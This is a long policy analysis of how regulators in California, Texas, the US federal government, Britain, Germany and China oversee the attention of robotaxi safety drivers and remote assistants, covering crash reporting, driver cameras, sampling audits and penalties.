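Safety drivers and remote staff can reasonably object to a camera that films their faces for an entire shift. The usual reply is that other people's lives depend on them and passengers cannot check on them. This is a strong argument for detecting sleep and phone use during the shift, but a weaker one for keeping the video afterwards.

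Under the EU's distraction rules, a system can warn drivers without keeping a record. The Commission's annexes require it to work without identifying anyone, retain only the data it needs to function, and operate as a closed loop. This protects drivers, but it also keeps an employer from learning that a particular driver gets a warning every night. An employer that wants to know has to add a separate recording system and justify it under data protection law.

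As a compromise, a company could save only a short clip around each alarm. At the rates assumed above, one-minute clips would average about half a minute of video per eight-hour shift. The car could also keep the last few hours of footage in a buffer, which it would continually overwrite unless there were a crash that investigators might need to review. Clips can still show passengers, who have not agreed to appear in a personnel file, so the camera should cover as little of the cabin as possible.

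Workers may also worry that the company will use the recordings for other purposes, such as timing toilet breaks or listening to conversations. They have little reason to trust a promise not to do so if managers can watch whenever they like. The company would be more convincing if it gave access only to a small safety team, logged each viewing and let workers see their own clips. Workers could then dispute a false alarm while they still remember what happened.

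Some supervisors may also get more false alarms than others. A detector with an average false alarm rate of 1% could have a rate of 0.5% for most people and 5% for a few with narrow eyes or thick glasses. Those few would get more than two false alarms per shift. Human review would clear most of these alarms, but a colleague would still be watching those supervisors far more often than anyone else. The company should therefore compare false alarm rates between individuals and adjust the detector for those with high rates.

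The strongest practical objection to monitoring is that it shifts the blame for bad working conditions onto the worker. An employer can schedule ten hours of night driving and then discipline whoever falls asleep. But monitoring data can also expose such a schedule. If alarms across the workforce double after the third hour, the stints are probably too long, and the company can learn this without identifying anyone.

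Disciplining drivers for tiredness may also make the data less reliable, because drivers who fear dismissal hide it. A driver who expects a paid break has a reason to report tiredness before the camera detects it. An employer that has checked the video can still treat deliberately watching television at the wheel as misconduct without discouraging tired drivers from asking for rest.

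## What does the law require of supervisors and their employers?

Most laws about supervisors require companies to use a qualified person, but fewer require that person to pay attention. California requires people who test automated cars to pay attention, but this rule never applies to rides with paying passengers, because companies may not charge for rides during testing. It also doesn't apply to Tesla's safety drivers in the Bay Area, whose cars count as Level 2.

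### California's test drivers

California finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026. One California DMV *Order to Adopt* covers testing on public roads. A second *Order to Adopt* covers "deployment", meaning operation outside a testing programme. In June, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver on board, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

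A company may test with a driver only if that driver has situational awareness, or is actively monitoring the car and can take control immediately. The definition of a test driver requires the ability to take over immediately, so situational awareness alone is not enough, even though the "or" read literally would allow it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that drivers must monitor the surroundings, the car's steering and braking, and the way the automation handles the road.

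A sleeping driver clearly fails to meet this requirement. A driver whose mind is wandering probably fails too, but an inspector would struggle to prove it. The rule also applies to the company, which must not test unless the driver meets the requirement. A company could therefore break the rule when its driver stops watching, even if it had told the driver to watch.

An earlier California DMV rule banned testing unless the driver was in the seat, monitoring the car and able to take over. The current version requires a driver in the seat who is "tasked with supervising" the car, which describes the driver's assignment rather than what the driver is doing. The change matters little while the separate attention rule remains, but a company accused of breaking the ban itself could now defend itself by showing that it had assigned the driver to supervise.

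A test driver needs a permit from the DMV and must have held a driving licence for three years. In those three years, the driver must have had no more than one violation point and must not have caused a crash that injured or killed anyone. A drink- or drug-driving conviction disqualifies the driver for ten years. The company must enrol its drivers in a state programme that sends employers updates on driving records, and must remove anyone who no longer qualifies from test driving.

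These checks exclude bad drivers but don't necessarily exclude bad supervisors. Someone may have a perfect record because they enjoy driving and give it their full attention, and they may be bored by a job that involves hardly any driving.

Training could address fatigue and complacency, but the rules do not list them among the required course's subjects. The course must include instruction at the wheel, in which an experienced driver explains what the automation can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also suit the trainee's experience and the maturity of the software. The company gives the DMV an outline of the course, but the rules set no minimum number of hours and do not require a test at the end.

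These testing rules also don't limit a test driver's hours in an ordinary car. The hours-of-service rules for lorries apply only to drivers of heavy goods vehicles, which weigh 10,001 pounds or more. Most robotaxis are far lighter, so the testing rules would let a company schedule a 14-hour shift in one.

California also requires a robotaxi company to complete 50,000 miles with test drivers before it can apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. At 120 miles a shift, that takes about 417 shifts. If a human needs to respond to a software error once every 20,000 miles, the drivers will face two or three such errors over the whole distance, too few to show whether they are good at catching them.

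### Remote drivers and remote assistants

A remote driver needs a DMV permit and must meet the same licence and record requirements as a test driver, because both may perform the driving task. The company has to train remote drivers for each kind of task and assess whether they are ready for it. It must also describe to the DMV its fatigue risk assessments and its plans to prevent fatigue and the errors it causes. It has to do less about fatigue for test drivers, although their job is more monotonous. Again, the hours limits apply only to heavy goods vehicles.

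A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, as well as training and certification for each type of request, but doesn't need a permit. The California DMV proposed individual permits but dropped them after commenters argued that assistants do not perform the driving task or its fallback. It also thought permits would burden companies with high staff turnover. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported permits for both roles and wanted the staff to be available to police investigating a crash.

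Dropping the permit probably reduces safety only slightly. A driving record is weak evidence of how well someone interprets a camera image, and companies must still keep a list of their assistants, with licence details, that investigators could request. The adopted rules require only these records, although the Assembly committee's paper says that companies must also tell the DMV who their assistants are. Remote drivers may have one violation point, although the paper says they may have none.

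California's rules require remote staff to hold a "valid driver's license" without saying who must have issued it. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV confirmed that foreign licences count. An earlier draft would have required all remote staff to work in California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' group, objected that this had no apparent safety benefit and could deter companies from other states. The adopted requirements for remote staff do not include this condition.

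What assistants know matters more than where they work. They must be trained on the automated driving system, their tools and when to pass a problem to someone else, but the training requirements do not expressly include California's traffic laws. A company must assess whether staff are ready for each type of request, and a sensible one would test them on school buses before letting them answer questions about school buses. But an assistant with a foreign licence could satisfy the listed requirements without studying when Californian drivers must stop for a school bus.

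The state sets no maximum number of cars per assistant. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an earlier draft would have made companies assess a maximum number of vehicles and describe it to the DMV. Companies must now describe how they decide how many assistants to have on duty. Waymo's 43 cars per assistant is lawful under this rule, and 200 might be too if the company's process produced that figure.

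A fixed ratio would be a crude alternative because it would not adjust to how much help the cars need, as a limit on waiting time would. California has adopted such a limit for calls from emergency officials. From 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing driverless testing permits must certify that staff who know the car's situation will answer these calls within 30 seconds. The deployment rules contain the same standard. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one of those calls led to the 53-minute wait. No equivalent limit applies when a car requests help from an assistant.

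Remote staff do not have to watch the cars either. The California DMV's earlier rules defined a "remote operator" as someone who "engages and monitors the autonomous vehicle". The current definitions of remote driver and remote assistant leave out monitoring. A company must continuously monitor a driverless car's status and its communication link, but it can use software for this. The new definitions describe the work of Waymo's assistants more accurately than the old one, but they also mean that no human has a legal duty to watch for errors a driverless car fails to notice.

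### Why Tesla's Bay Area drivers fall outside the rules

The DMV's rules apply to cars with automation at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, the human is legally still the driver, so a company can put a safety driver in the car and charge for rides without a testing or deployment permit. Perversely, a company that says its software needs constant human supervision doesn't have to follow the rules on how to select and train the human.

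| California | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant | Level 2 driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit under the automated vehicle rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Licence | Held for three years | Held for three years | Valid licence | Ordinary driving licence |
| Training | Required | Required, with assessment for each task | Required, with assessment for each type of request | Not covered |
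| Hours in an ordinary car | No limit in these rules | No limit, but a description of fatigue risks | No limit in these rules | 12 hours' driving in 24 for taxi and ride-hailing app drivers |
| Duty of attention | Explicit | Not explicit | Not explicit | Through ordinary traffic law |

According to the committee's paper, the limit is 12 hours, after which a driver must take a continuous break of at least six hours. Another oddity is that this limit applies to an Uber driver who uses Full Self-Driving in his own car, but not to a remote driver who moves robotaxis from an office.

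Ordinary traffic law still covers Level 2 drivers. California bars drivers from using a phone while holding it and from watching entertainment on a screen. These rules are fairly easy to apply if somebody sees the driver, but a driver could obey both and still spend half the trip looking at a map on the central touchscreen. Police usually notice an inattentive driver because the car drifts or brakes late, but when software is steering, the car may drive well until the moment the driver is needed.

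The UN rules on Level 2 systems would require the car to check the driver's gaze, but the United States does not apply them. Whether a Bay Area safety driver gets a warning therefore depends on how Tesla designs its monitoring.

The DMV might be able to bring such services under its rules. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle includes one "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. When deciding whether a car qualifies, the DMV can consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage, so Tesla's claims of millions of miles without staff on board in Texas and Florida look relevant. Tesla could reply that the features it switches on in California always require a driver, and the level those features reach when engaged does matter under the rules. The DMV would have the stronger case if it could show that the Californian cars run the same software as those in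 Austin.

If the rules did apply, Tesla would have to stop charging for rides until it had a deployment permit; a testing permit would not be enough. Deployment would not necessarily restore the duty to watch. For Level 3 cars, the deployment rules describe a "fallback-ready user", who sits in the driver's seat and must respond to requests to take over and to evident failures. That person does not have to look for errors that the car does not report.

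### Texas and federal law

Texas law mainly regulates the company and the car. Since 2017 it has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator for traffic offences while the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is on board. Since May 2026, under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies have also needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver.

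To get the authorisation, a company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automation fails. It must also give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The conditions do not require remote assistants to hold a licence, and they do not limit assistants' hours or the number of cars each person handles. Tesla did not need the state's approval when it began removing safety monitors from its Austin cars in January 2026, because the authorisation requirement had not yet started.

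The Texan approach makes clear who is responsible for a traffic offence and leaves companies free to replace people with better software. But it gives companies little guidance on the people they still use, and a company can certify that its car obeys traffic law without considering what happens when an assistant gives the car a wrong answer about a school bus.

Federal law leaves most rules for supervisors and their employers to the states, which license drivers. NHTSA regulates vehicles and can act when a car's driver monitoring is defective, as it did before Tesla's 2023 recall. Federal limits on drivers' hours cover lorries and larger passenger vehicles, but not the staff of an ordinary robotaxi.

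Congress has considered a national framework, the SELF DRIVE Act. As introduced in the House in early 2026, it would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the automation is acceptably safe. California already asks for a safety case, which for driverless cars must explain what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, what they see and how long the signal takes. A safety case can address supervisors' attention well if the regulator insists on measurements. Otherwise, a company might describe only its training course.

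### Britain and Germany

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A robotaxi that depends on a watchful safety driver does not meet this definition, so the person at the wheel keeps a driver's ordinary duties. This avoids California's perverse result, because a company cannot claim that its car drives itself while relying on somebody to catch its mistakes.

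Once the government authorises a car as self-driving, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is engaged, but must take over when the system signals them to. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey. The act leaves the detailed requirements for operators to regulations.

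A separate permit for automated passenger services can cover trials as well as finished services. It exempts them from taxi, private hire and bus licensing, which would otherwise include checks on the driver. During a trial, the permit's conditions can replace some of these checks for the safety driver. The government planned to open the scheme to pilots in spring 2026 and to implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

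Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more specific about the remote role. Every car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres from outside the car. If the car cannot resolve a situation, it proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and decides whether to approve. The supervisor must also switch off the automation when the car signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

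All these duties start with a signal from the car, so the technical supervisor does not have to watch it continuously. Someone who may be responsible for several cars can realistically meet such duties. But like remote assistance elsewhere, these duties do not cover errors that the car fails to detect.

Germany's 2022 implementing ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, as well as a driving licence and training. These requirements suit someone who has to interpret a fault in the braking system. They seem excessive for confirming that a traffic light is out, and a mechanical engineering degree does not make anyone better at spotting a child behind a parked van.

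Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025, which permits it for a five-year trial period. The person at the remote controls counts as the driver and must therefore watch the road like any other driver. By contrast, a person at the wheel of a Level 3 car may turn away from the traffic while the automation drives, but must stay receptive enough to take over on request or when it is obviously necessary. This role is close to that of California's fallback-ready user.

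### China

Chinese rules differ between cities. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, require the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 car to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and be ready to take over. This duty is as explicit as California's for test drivers and stricter than Germany's for Level 3. The driver is responsible for traffic violations, or the owner or manager if a fully automated car has no driver.

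National guidelines that the transport ministry issued in December 2023 let fully automated taxis use remote safety officers instead of staff on board, if the city agrees. Unusually, the guidelines also set a numerical limit of three cars per remote officer. Taxis at lower levels of automation need a person on board.

Three cars per operator is far below the 40 at WeRide and the 20 at Pony.ai. Both companies may still be following the rules, because the guidelines are for trial use, cities run their own pilot schemes, and a company may count its staff differently from the ministry. But the gap suggests that a fixed ratio can quickly become outdated. Three cars might be sensible for someone who watches them all, but an assistant who only answers requests would be idle for most of the day.

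China has also drafted a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Such a standard can require the car to check whether its driver is ready to take over, but transport and labour rules would still govern working hours and staffing.

### Attention, qualifications and evidence

The differences are clearest for the remote staff of a car with nobody at the wheel:

| Place | Who may do the job | Cars per person | What the person must do | Who answers for the driving |
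|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote assistant with a valid licence and training | No limit | Respond to requests and emergency officials | Police send notices of violations to the manufacturer |
| Texas | Not specified in the authorisation conditions | No limit | Not specified | Owner of the automated driving system |
| Germany | Technical supervisor with a technical qualification and a licence | No fixed number | Respond to the car's signals | The car's keeper must ensure that the supervisor's duties are carried out |
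| Britain | Staff of a licensed operator, with details left to regulations | Left to regulations | Deal with problems during the journey | The authorised company |
| China | Remote safety officer | Three, under the 2023 guidelines | Varies by city | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |

None of these rules requires one person to watch dozens of cars, which is reasonable because nobody could do it. A law that required it would only give people someone to blame. It makes more sense to require proof that a driverless car's software detects its own problems and that staff respond correctly to its requests for help.

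Continuous attention is a reasonable duty for a person at the wheel of a car that still needs supervision. California's test drivers and Shenzhen's drivers have that duty explicitly, and Level 2 drivers have it as part of driving. A company can prove a driver's qualifications with a licence and a training certificate, but the law requires hardly any proof that the driver was watching. In California, a company must submit an outline of its training course and certify its drivers' records. The testing rules do not require a camera that faces the driver, a measurement of how many errors drivers miss, or a check of any recordings. The car must save data from the automation's sensors for at least 30 seconds before a collision, but it does not have to record the driver's gaze.

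Uber could have complied with rules like these without changing much. Before the Tempe crash, it had trained Vasquez, banned phones and put a camera in her car. California's current rules would have required Uber to give the DMV her name, her driving record and a description of her training, but would not have required anyone to watch the video.

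## How could a regulator find out that a supervisor was not watching?

A regulator could find out from video of the supervisor, but the employer usually holds the video, and American authorities don't routinely collect it. They collect reports of crashes, faults and stranded cars, none of which measures attention. A regulator with access to the video could check it quickly by sampling. If 1% of ten-second clips show a lapse, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one and takes about 50 minutes to watch.

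### Where the evidence is

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside observation | A phone in the hand, a slumped head | Remote staff and nearly all of the trip | Police |
| Passenger reports | Sleep, phone use | Remote staff, trips without passengers | The passenger, then whoever receives the complaint |
| Crash reports | A crash with the automation on | Lapses that caused no crash | The company writes them |
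| In-cabin video | Gaze, sleep, phone use | Mind-wandering | The company |
| Monitoring-system logs | Warnings and the driver's responses | Lapses the system did not detect | The company or carmaker |
| Vehicle data recorder | Speed, braking and steering before a crash | Where the driver was looking | The car's owner |
| Remote-desk records | Requests, answers, response times | Whether the assistant understood the scene | The company |
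| Unannounced inspection | Behaviour during the visit | Behaviour the rest of the time | The regulator |

A police officer beside the road would learn little about whether a supervisor was watching, because the officer sees into a passing car for only a second or two. The Uber operator in Tempe looked down 34% of the time, so an officer would have had about a one in three chance of seeing her look down, but a driver checking the speed would have looked the same.

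Passengers can watch a supervisor who is in the car for the whole trip. The man who filmed a Tesla safety driver asleep said he had complained through the company's app and received no reply. A regulator does not learn of such a complaint unless the passenger also publishes it, so a rule could require companies to forward complaints about sleeping or distracted supervisors.

Data recorders show how the car moved but not whether the driver was watching. A robotaxi company owns the data from its cars' recorders, but a ride-hailing driver who uses their own car usually owns its data, so investigators may need consent or a court order to get it.

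A monitoring log can help a regulator choose which video to check, as long as the log also records when the camera could not see the driver's eyes.

An inspector can hail a robotaxi like any other customer. This works well if drivers are often inattentive. But if a driver falls asleep on one trip in a hundred, inspectors would need 299 rides for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is about 100 hours at 20 minutes a ride. Inspectors can also visit the offices where remote assistants work, but half of Waymo's assistants are abroad, where an American regulator has no automatic right to enter their offices.

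### What federal crash reports show

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. They have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit another vehicle or object, or no other vehicle was involved.

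Companies do not have to file monthly crash reports for Level 2 cars. If a Tesla safety driver in the Bay Area dozes off and the car dents a parked van, Tesla need not report the crash as long as nobody goes to hospital and no air bag opens. Tesla would have to report the same crash if it involved one of its Austin robotaxis.

When a company learns something new about a serious crash, it must update fields in its report to NHTSA such as the severity, the damage, the car's movement and the availability of data. None of these fields covers what the supervisor was doing. A company can describe that in the narrative, but it may claim the narrative is confidential, as Tesla does, and NHTSA then cannot share the confidential parts with state governments. California avoids this problem by requiring companies with testing permits to send the full report to the state too.

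In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responded to 14 comments on the order and left it unchanged, declining to add near misses, total mileage or independent verification. The agency argued that the order provides early warning of defects, and that investigators can request more detail. That is reasonable for finding defective cars, especially as the agency expects more than 9,500 reports a year, but it is a poor way to find inattentive operators because most lapses do not cause a crash. For example, the order would not have required anyone to report that the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap.

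NHTSA also decided against separate requirements for commercial ride-hailing, so a crash involving a Level 2 system falls under the same reporting rules on a paid Uber trip as on a private one.

Even the crash count may be incomplete. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amended order for failing to deal meaningfully with underreporting. In June 2026, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether Tesla, by relying on automatic data transmission, could miss crashes that damage the car's communications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as higher automation and vice versa, which matters here because the level determines whether anyone had a duty to watch.

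The agency checks for missing crashes by comparing companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Companies that fail to report also face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Both measures encourage companies to report crashes, but a company that never checks whether its supervisors are watching will have no lapses in attention to report.

In July 2026, NHTSA opened a public docket that includes remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). New federal guidance could recommend what records companies should keep, but companies would not have to follow it.

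### What California counts now

Until 2026, companies that tested automated cars in California reported *disengagements*. These were occasions when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control. The California DMV stopped collecting the reports because, in its view, they included many precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its new monthly reports cover more specific events:

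| Report | What a company must count |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automation from driving reliably |
| Hard braking | Each time the automation brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it |
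| Mileage | Miles that each car drives in autonomous mode |

According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies must file all of these except the braking reports for commercial services as well as tests.

Failure reports don't measure attention, and they can make a company with inattentive drivers look better. Suppose the software malfunctions 100 times in each of two fleets. Drivers in the first fleet are attentive and take over 95 times. Drivers in the second take over only 60 times, and the other 40 malfunctions end without a crash. If companies report only the malfunctions in which a driver took over, the first reports 95 failures and the second reports 60, so the company with less attentive drivers appears to have better software.

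The old disengagement reports had the same flaw, but they also included needless takeovers. The DMV has good reason to ignore these takeovers when judging software, but they are useful for judging drivers because they help to distinguish reluctance to act from failure to recognise errors.

The braking reports count the times the software braked hard. They miss the most dangerous errors, when the software should have braked but didn't and a supervisor was most needed. In Tempe, Uber's software planned only a gradual slowdown, so that crash would probably not have appeared in a braking report.

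Immobilisation reports contain more information about remote staff. A company must state how many minutes the car was stopped, whether remote assistance tried to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 metres. Previously, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

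But the reports do not separate the wait for a remote assistant from the wait for a roadside crew. A car that stood still for 25 minutes may have waited 20 minutes for the assistant to respond, or only one. And a car that waits 20 minutes for an answer and then drives on by itself does not count as immobilised, so the delay may never appear in a report.

### What California can demand

Police can send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. The California DMV may then demand data on the car's sensors, speed, acceleration, braking and steering, along with camera footage that shows what the software was tracking. It can also ask for audio and video, but the period the rule mentions runs from the start of the police stop until the company receives the notice. A supervisor's lapse would have happened before the violation. The rule's list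 is not exhaustive, so the DMV could ask for earlier footage, including any from inside the cabin.

The DMV can ask a company for preliminary information about any incident without waiting for a police notice. The incident can be one that a member of the public credibly reports or that appears on a public website, so a passenger's video of a sleeping test driver would be enough to justify a request. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer. If the DMV then makes a formal request, the company must provide everything requested, including videos.

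These powers are broad, but they depend on someone noticing an incident and on the evidence still existing. Companies must preserve the sensor data from a collision for three years, but a company that doesn't use driver-facing cameras has no cabin video to provide. Tesla's Bay Area service is also outside these rules.

A regulator also needs the original files. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before it showed the dragging.

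### What lorries and trains record

Since December 2017, US federal rules have required most long-distance lorry drivers to use an electronic logging device. It connects to the engine and records when the lorry moves, which makes hours harder to falsify than in a paper logbook. Inspectors can check the log at the roadside. The log shows how long someone has been driving, but not whether they slept well or are watching the road.

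Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the effects in 2021. They found fewer violations of the limits on working hours but no fall in crashes. Drivers at small firms committed more unsafe driving offences such as speeding, possibly to cover the same distance in less time. Robotaxi staff have no such reason to speed, but a company that has to limit its assistants' hours could give each of them more cars, so a log of hours should also record the workload.

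California already applies the lorry rules to remote drivers of heavy automated lorries, whose logs must be available for inspection at the company's terminal. It could extend this requirement to robotaxi staff without creating a new kind of record.

Railways check more directly whether the driver is responsive. Many locomotives have an *alerter*, which sounds an alarm if the driver has not touched the controls for a while and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. In the United States, the interval at 60 mph is about 40 seconds. That interval is useful if a train driver has collapsed, but a robotaxi at 30 mph covers more than 500 metres in 40 seconds. A shorter interval would annoy attentive drivers, and an inattentive one could still learn to respond without looking up.

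Alerters also miss many distractions. In 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators established from phone records that he had been texting, as the Tempe investigators used records from a streaming service. Such records are good evidence after a crash, but a regulator could hardly obtain them for every shift.

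In 2023, the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring inward-facing cameras in the leading locomotives of passenger trains. Investigators can use the footage to see what the driver was doing, but serious train crashes are so rare that it will take a long time to tell whether the cameras prevent any.

The evidence on cameras in lorries is better. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech studied two haulage firms that installed cameras to save a clip whenever a lorry braked or swerved sharply. Managers used the clips to coach drivers. The rate of safety-related events fell by more than a third at one firm and by about half at the other, compared with the weeks before coaching. The study suggests that video helps when managers use it to coach drivers, although something else could have changed at the firms over the same period.

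The same trigger would work badly for safety drivers. A lorry driver who is not watching tends to brake late and hard, which makes the camera save a clip. When a safety driver is not watching, the software usually keeps driving smoothly, so the camera saves nothing. An audit of safety drivers therefore has to include randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving.

### How many clips would an audit need?

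Let p be the share of clips that show a lapse. The chance that one randomly chosen clip shows no lapse is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n clips shows one is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Clips that show a lapse | Clips needed | Viewing time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
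| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 83 hours |

The size of the fleet makes almost no difference to the number of clips a regulator needs to review. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, about 4.8 million of them with a test driver. At an assumed average of 15 mph, the supervised miles took about 320,000 hours, and 299 clips would still be enough to detect a 1% lapse rate across the state.

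If the regulator finds no lapse in 299 clips, it can be 95% confident that the true lapse rate is no higher than about 1%. But if the rate were 0.1%, a sample of 299 would find a lapse only 26% of the time. Over an eight-hour shift, 0.1% is 29 seconds, which is long enough to miss a pedestrian.

The Tempe operator would have been much easier to catch. If Uber had checked eight random moments in the video of her last trip, there would have been a 96% chance that she was looking down in at least one of them. A single downward glance proves little, but it would have given Uber a reason to watch the rest of the video.

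The regulator has to define a lapse before it draws the sample. Closed eyes and phone use are fairly clear lapses, but the definition must state how long a supervisor can look away before it counts as one. Reviewers will also miss some lapses. If they spot only 80% of them, detecting a 1% lapse rate takes 373 clips.

The company must not choose the clips. Suppose its overall lapse rate is 1%, but it submits 299 clips of well-rested drivers in their first hour, who have a rate of 0.1%. The chance of finding a lapse drops from 95% to 26%, although every clip is genuine. The regulator could prevent this as follows:

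1. The company submits a list of all supervised shifts, including the driver, the car and the times.
2. The regulator compares the list with each car's reported mileage to check that no shift is missing.
3. After the shifts are over, the regulator picks random moments from them.
4. The company hands over the original footage within a few days.
5. The regulator counts a missing clip as a lapse unless the company can prove a technical fault.

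Drivers would not know which moments the regulator would pick, so they could not behave well only for the audit. The company would have to keep all footage until the regulator had picked them, perhaps for a month, and could then delete the rest.

The sample also has to cover all the drivers. If one driver in a hundred never watches the road and the others always do, about 1% of clips show a lapse. But a regulator that takes all 299 clips from ten randomly chosen drivers has a 90% chance of missing the inattentive driver.

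Remote assistants are there to give correct answers, so the regulator should sample their requests instead of moments. Reviewers would compare each answer with the video that the assistant saw. Reviewing 299 requests at two minutes each would take about ten hours. But the most dangerous requests may be rare. If one request in 1,000 involves a school bus with its stop arm out, a random sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of including at least one. The regulator should therefore draw a separate sample of requests about school buses, emergency vehicles and other serious hazards.

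### The minimum record

An audit depends on records that companies would have to keep for every shift, even when nothing goes wrong:

| | Person in the car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who was on duty | Name, car and seat | Name, office and authorised types of request |
| For how long | Start, end and breaks | Start, end and breaks |
| For how many vehicles | One | Cars in service, staff on duty and requests waiting |
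| What alerts | Each warning, and any time the camera could not see the person's eyes | Each request and when it arrived |
| What responses | When and how the person responded, and every takeover | When the person opened the request, the answer, and what the car then did |

All the clocks have to agree, or investigators cannot match an assistant's answer with the car's position. The company should also record its own checks, including those that find nothing. Uber did not record its checks, so nobody could later tell how often its managers had made them.

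California already requires companies to keep an up-to-date list of the requests that each assistant is qualified to answer. The DMV can use that list to find out who was qualified to answer a question about a school bus, but not who answered it or how many other requests were waiting.

The record is hardest to compile for a ride-hailing driver who uses Level 2 assistance in his own car. The ride-hailing company knows when he was carrying a passenger, and the carmaker may know when the automation was on and whether it issued warnings. A regulator would need both sets of data to find out whether he ignored warnings on a paid trip. A rule would therefore have to require both companies to keep their records and supply them in a form that lets the regulator match them.

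## Who should be penalised for a lapse, and does the penalty work?

A regulator that finds a lapse should usually penalise the company, which sets the shifts, installs the cameras and decides whether anyone watches the footage. Supervisors deserve punishment for lapses they choose, such as watching a video at the wheel, but punishing them for a wandering mind would achieve little. For both companies and supervisors, a modest penalty that usually follows a lapse should deter more than a large one that rarely does.

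### The available penalties

| Penalty | Who bears it | Who imposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fine and licence points | Supervisor | Police and courts | An officer has to see the offence |
| Criminal charge | Supervisor, in principle also the company | Prosecutors and courts | Usually follows only a death or serious injury |
| Dismissal | Supervisor | Employer | The employer decides how hard to look |
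| Fine | Company | Regulators and courts | Often tiny compared with the company's revenue |
| Limit on fleet, area, roads or hours | Company | Permit authority | Passengers lose part of the service |
| Order to put a driver back on board | Company | Permit authority | Depends on another person's attention |
| Suspension or revocation of a permit | Company | Permit authority | So drastic that the authority may hesitate |

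In California, a company has to remove a test driver from the job if they have more than one point on their licence. An ordinary driver there risks losing their licence at four points in 12 months. But holding a phone, the most likely offence, carries a base fine of $20 and no point the first time. A second offence within 36 months carries a $50 base fine and adds a point, so police could catch a test driver twice and the driver would still qualify.

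Points are no use against a remote assistant, whom no police officer ever sees and who may hold a foreign licence.

Dismissal works as a penalty only if the employer checks how operators behave. Apparently nobody at Uber had reviewed the videos of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whom prosecutors charged after the Tempe crash.

### California's notice of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. California has since created a notice that goes to the manufacturer instead. A DMV spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that ordinary citations must go to a licensed person, whereas the manufacturer is responsible for correcting a driverless car's behaviour.

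According to the rules and California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. An officer sees a car break a traffic law and confirms that the automation was on.
2. The officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate.
3. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise, the officer sends it to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
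4. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car seemed to endanger people.
5. The DMV reviews the incident and may demand more data.
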